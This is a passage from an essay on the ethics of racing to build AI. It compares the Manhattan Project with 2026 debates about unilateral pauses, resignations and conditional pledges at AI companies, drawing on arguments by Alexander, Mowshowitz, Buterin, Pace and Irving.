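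His case also shows two weaknesses in this kind of maxim. First, his reason for building was probably out of date by the time he reached Los Alamos, since Germany had already decided against a full programme. He could not have known this, and the people running the project, who had more chance to find out, had no pressing reason to tell him. Second, he could withdraw only his future work. The Americans tested a bomb seven months after he left, using whatever he had already contributed. So someone who intends to leave once the rival stops should probably ask before she joins how much of her work she could take back.

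Rotblat later doubted his original reasoning as well. He came to think that Hitler, facing defeat, would have ordered a nuclear attack on London whatever the consequences. If so, the threat of retaliation would have failed in the case it was meant for, and Rotblat had joined the project because he misjudged what the bomb could do.

Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly and agreed not to tell his colleagues why. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped persuade the American government to start the project, stayed. In 1945 he organized a petition against using the bomb on Japan, but it had little success. Neither man quit and also warned the public while the project was running, which wartime secrecy would have made very difficult.

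### Stop unilaterally, raise awareness

AI researchers can do both, and in the autumn of 2026 a dispute began over whether they should. The blogger Scott Alexander published a post called "Against SURA", his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the definition. According to Alexander, the people he is criticizing claim that any company that takes the danger seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it. He says they also claim that its employees should quit, including safety staff and those who think their employer is better than its competitors, and that countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others, such as China, carry on.

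The word "unilaterally" makes this a dispute about partial compliance. Alexander would like a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A, but he doubts that it will happen, so he wants to preserve Plan C. Under Plan C, the more careful companies get as far ahead as they can, pause when AI is about to become dangerously powerful, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before the reckless companies catch up. He argues that if careful people quit now, there may be nobody left to carry out this plan.

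His argument adds a schedule to the safer-hands maxim, and it depends on the careful companies having a lead they can use. In an exchange reported by Mowshowitz, Alexander estimated the overall chance of doom at 25% and thought that a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka answered that he found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous CA23 (2026), expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, but grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

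Mowshowitz concedes that Plan C would suffer if every careful person stopped, but he doubts that one more resignation would hurt it much. A resignation might weaken a careful company slightly while warning a great many people. This is a fair point against Alexander. But if one resignation hardly affects Plan C, it may hardly affect Plan A either, unless the person who resigns is well known or has something new to say.

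Alexander had compared working at an AI company with using its products. Mowshowitz calls this the familiar argument that it is fine to do an evil thing because somebody else will, and he rejects it completely. He does allow that a person who weighs the costs and benefits might still decide to help build the technology, as long as she does not pretend that doing so is innocent. Korsgaard's two levels lead to much the same result, since a person who is permitted to fall short of an ideal still falls short of it.

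On 28 November Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He appealed to the Golden Rule and to Kant's imperative, which he took to mean treating people in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same. He reminded Alexander of an old essay in which Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, which serve good and bad people equally well, from asymmetric ones, which favour the good. Violence is symmetric because a bad man's punches hurt as much as a good man's, while logical argument is asymmetric because it works better for people who are right.

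Racing looks like a symmetric weapon, because a careful company can say that it must get ahead of worse rivals, and a rival equally sure of its own virtue can say the same. Buterin compares Alexander's careful plan with a blunt post by an American entrepreneur who wants his own side to dominate. He concludes that the two are almost the same, since in both the good people have to build the dangerous technology before the bad people do. He also suspects that in many conflicts both sides have some right to think they are just.

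This is a good argument against adopting the safer-hands maxim without evidence, because everyone who is sincere but mistaken can adopt it too. But it does not settle the hardest case. If Buterin asks only how things would go if everyone gave up racing, Alexander can ask, as Parfit did, what to do when they won't.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander giving more or less that answer. His first choice was a mutual pause including governments, and his second was a pause among the most careful companies. But he had never suggested that the better side should surrender if people try their hardest for a fair bargain and fail. He supports one American political party as the lesser of two evils, though he thinks both behave viciously. He hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons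 but would not ask one to do it alone. He thinks Twitter is terrible but stays on it to avoid leaving it to bad people.

On 3 December Pace offered other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government, if it defeated the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another comparison, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and some people build an equally deadly competitor, which they plan to make safe once everybody has joined.

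These comparisons differ from Alexander's in what the better side does. Ukraine's army can defend the country without endangering the whole world, and voting for the lesser evil is not itself the disaster that voters fear. The second social network kills its users just as the first does. People who think nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent AI believe the careful company is like the second network, since its care will not help if the system escapes. Alexander thinks alignment would probably succeed under a good plan, so for him the careful company's product is different. Much of the moral dispute thus comes from disagreement about whether careful people can make the technology safe.

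Even Alexander's nuclear example is not very close to the case of AI. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, and its enemies' fear of them may protect it. An AI system that nobody can control doesn't protect anyone, but one that its builders can control might deter a rival, and Alexander is relying on that possibility.

Pace's story about Mexico, however, leaves out what makes the engineer's case hard. The government has already defeated the cartels, so the second militia can no longer say that somebody worse will take power. The story shows that a government able to stop everyone should not spare the better-intentioned builder, and Alexander, who wants a mutual pause, could agree. But neither the engineer nor her company can stop everyone. The second social network is a better comparison because the first one is still spreading.

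### Pausing first

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (3 November 2026) that a company has options besides stopping forever and racing, though both sides sometimes argue as if it did not. He proposes that a leading company halt its frontier training runs, say so publicly, and resume if the pause does not lead others to pause. It would move its staff to alignment and to improving existing products instead of dismissing them, so they would not go to work for a rival. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, and invite other companies and governments to strengthen the definition later.

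A pause like this lets a developer act on the reciprocal maxim while avoiding a deadlock in which every developer waits for the others to stop. A developer who pauses for a limited time accepts a small disadvantage to find out whether the others share the maxim.

Whether pausing first is worth the risk depends on how likely the others are to follow. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe if the race goes on and a 10% chance if everyone pauses. If it pauses for three months and nobody follows, it loses part of its lead, and the chance rises to 33%. Pausing then lowers the overall risk if the others are more than about 13% likely to join. These figures are invented, but they show why a company that expects its rivals to refuse may still have reason to try. The calculation changes if the company thinks its lead is the main thing preventing a catastrophe.

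Irving also disputes that a conditional promise is always easier to get from a company than a simple pause. A company that promises to stop if others stop has to judge whether they have stopped, often from ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely act on. A promise to pause for three months doesn't require that judgment.

### What the reciprocal maxim demands

Willing an end includes willing the means to it, so a company that sincerely holds the reciprocal maxim has to help create a situation in which everybody can stop, not just watch its competitors and wait. That includes telling them what it would accept.

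A company's offer to stop if others stop is useful only if it is specific. If "the others" means every laboratory on earth, including ones that are years behind, the condition will never be met and the company has promised nothing. It could instead name the competitors that matter, the training it would halt and for how long, and the evidence it would accept. If a rival then met the conditions and the company made them stricter, people would have good reason to think that the company had been acting on the gain maxim all along.

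Rivals will doubt the company for the same reasons that it doubts them, so it should let outsiders check its own conduct before it demands to check theirs. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had agreed by December 2026 to at least some form of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. By then, Amodei had published a second essay on pacing the frontier, which listed five things he thought AI legislation should include and steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Asking for a law is good evidence of a company's sincerity if the law would bind that company as tightly as its rivals.

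Critics doubt that Anthropic meets this standard. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, records an exchange in which Nathan Calvin listed conduct that seemed to him at odds with the company's calls for caution. He cited deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". He also cited a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law and, in his view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Amodei answered with costly choices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model, filtering aggressively for biological dangers and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

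The items on Calvin's list do not all count equally against the reciprocal maxim. A company that holds it may keep buying computing power while there is no agreement, because the maxim allows it to continue until the others stop. Supporting a law that made it harder to stop everyone would be more serious, since the company would be obstructing the means to its own stated end. People disagree about whether the draft bill would have had that effect, and the bill also contained provisions that critics thought were good. The remark about second place might mean either that a company needs influence to make others safer or that it will not accept any agreement under which it stops being first.

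The maxim also limits how a company may continue when the others refuse. Its purpose is only to avoid giving them the lead, so a company that is six months ahead has no reason under this maxim to try for twelve. It can use some of that lead to work on safety now. If Kant's rule for states at war is a good guide, the company also may not do things that would make a later agreement impossible. For example, it may not secretly break a pause, because that would give every rival a reason to reject the next one.

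An engineer cannot offer a treaty, but she can make a conditional promise to her colleagues. In the example of a project that needs ten of a hundred people, the work stops only if at least ninety-one refuse. Anyone who refuses alone gives up her job without stopping the work. She could instead sign a pledge to leave if ninety others sign it, and until then she would give up little. Signing would be sensible even if nine of the hundred were enthusiasts who would never sign, because the remaining ninety-one would be just enough.

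With ten enthusiasts, the pledge could never take effect, however many others signed, so the engineer would need help from outside the project. She could tell the public and the government what she knows about the danger, ask for a law that binds the enthusiasts too, and promise to obey it. She might lose her job for this. If she says she would stop as soon as everyone else did, but will not risk anything to help make that happen, her colleagues may reasonably suspect she prefers things as they are.
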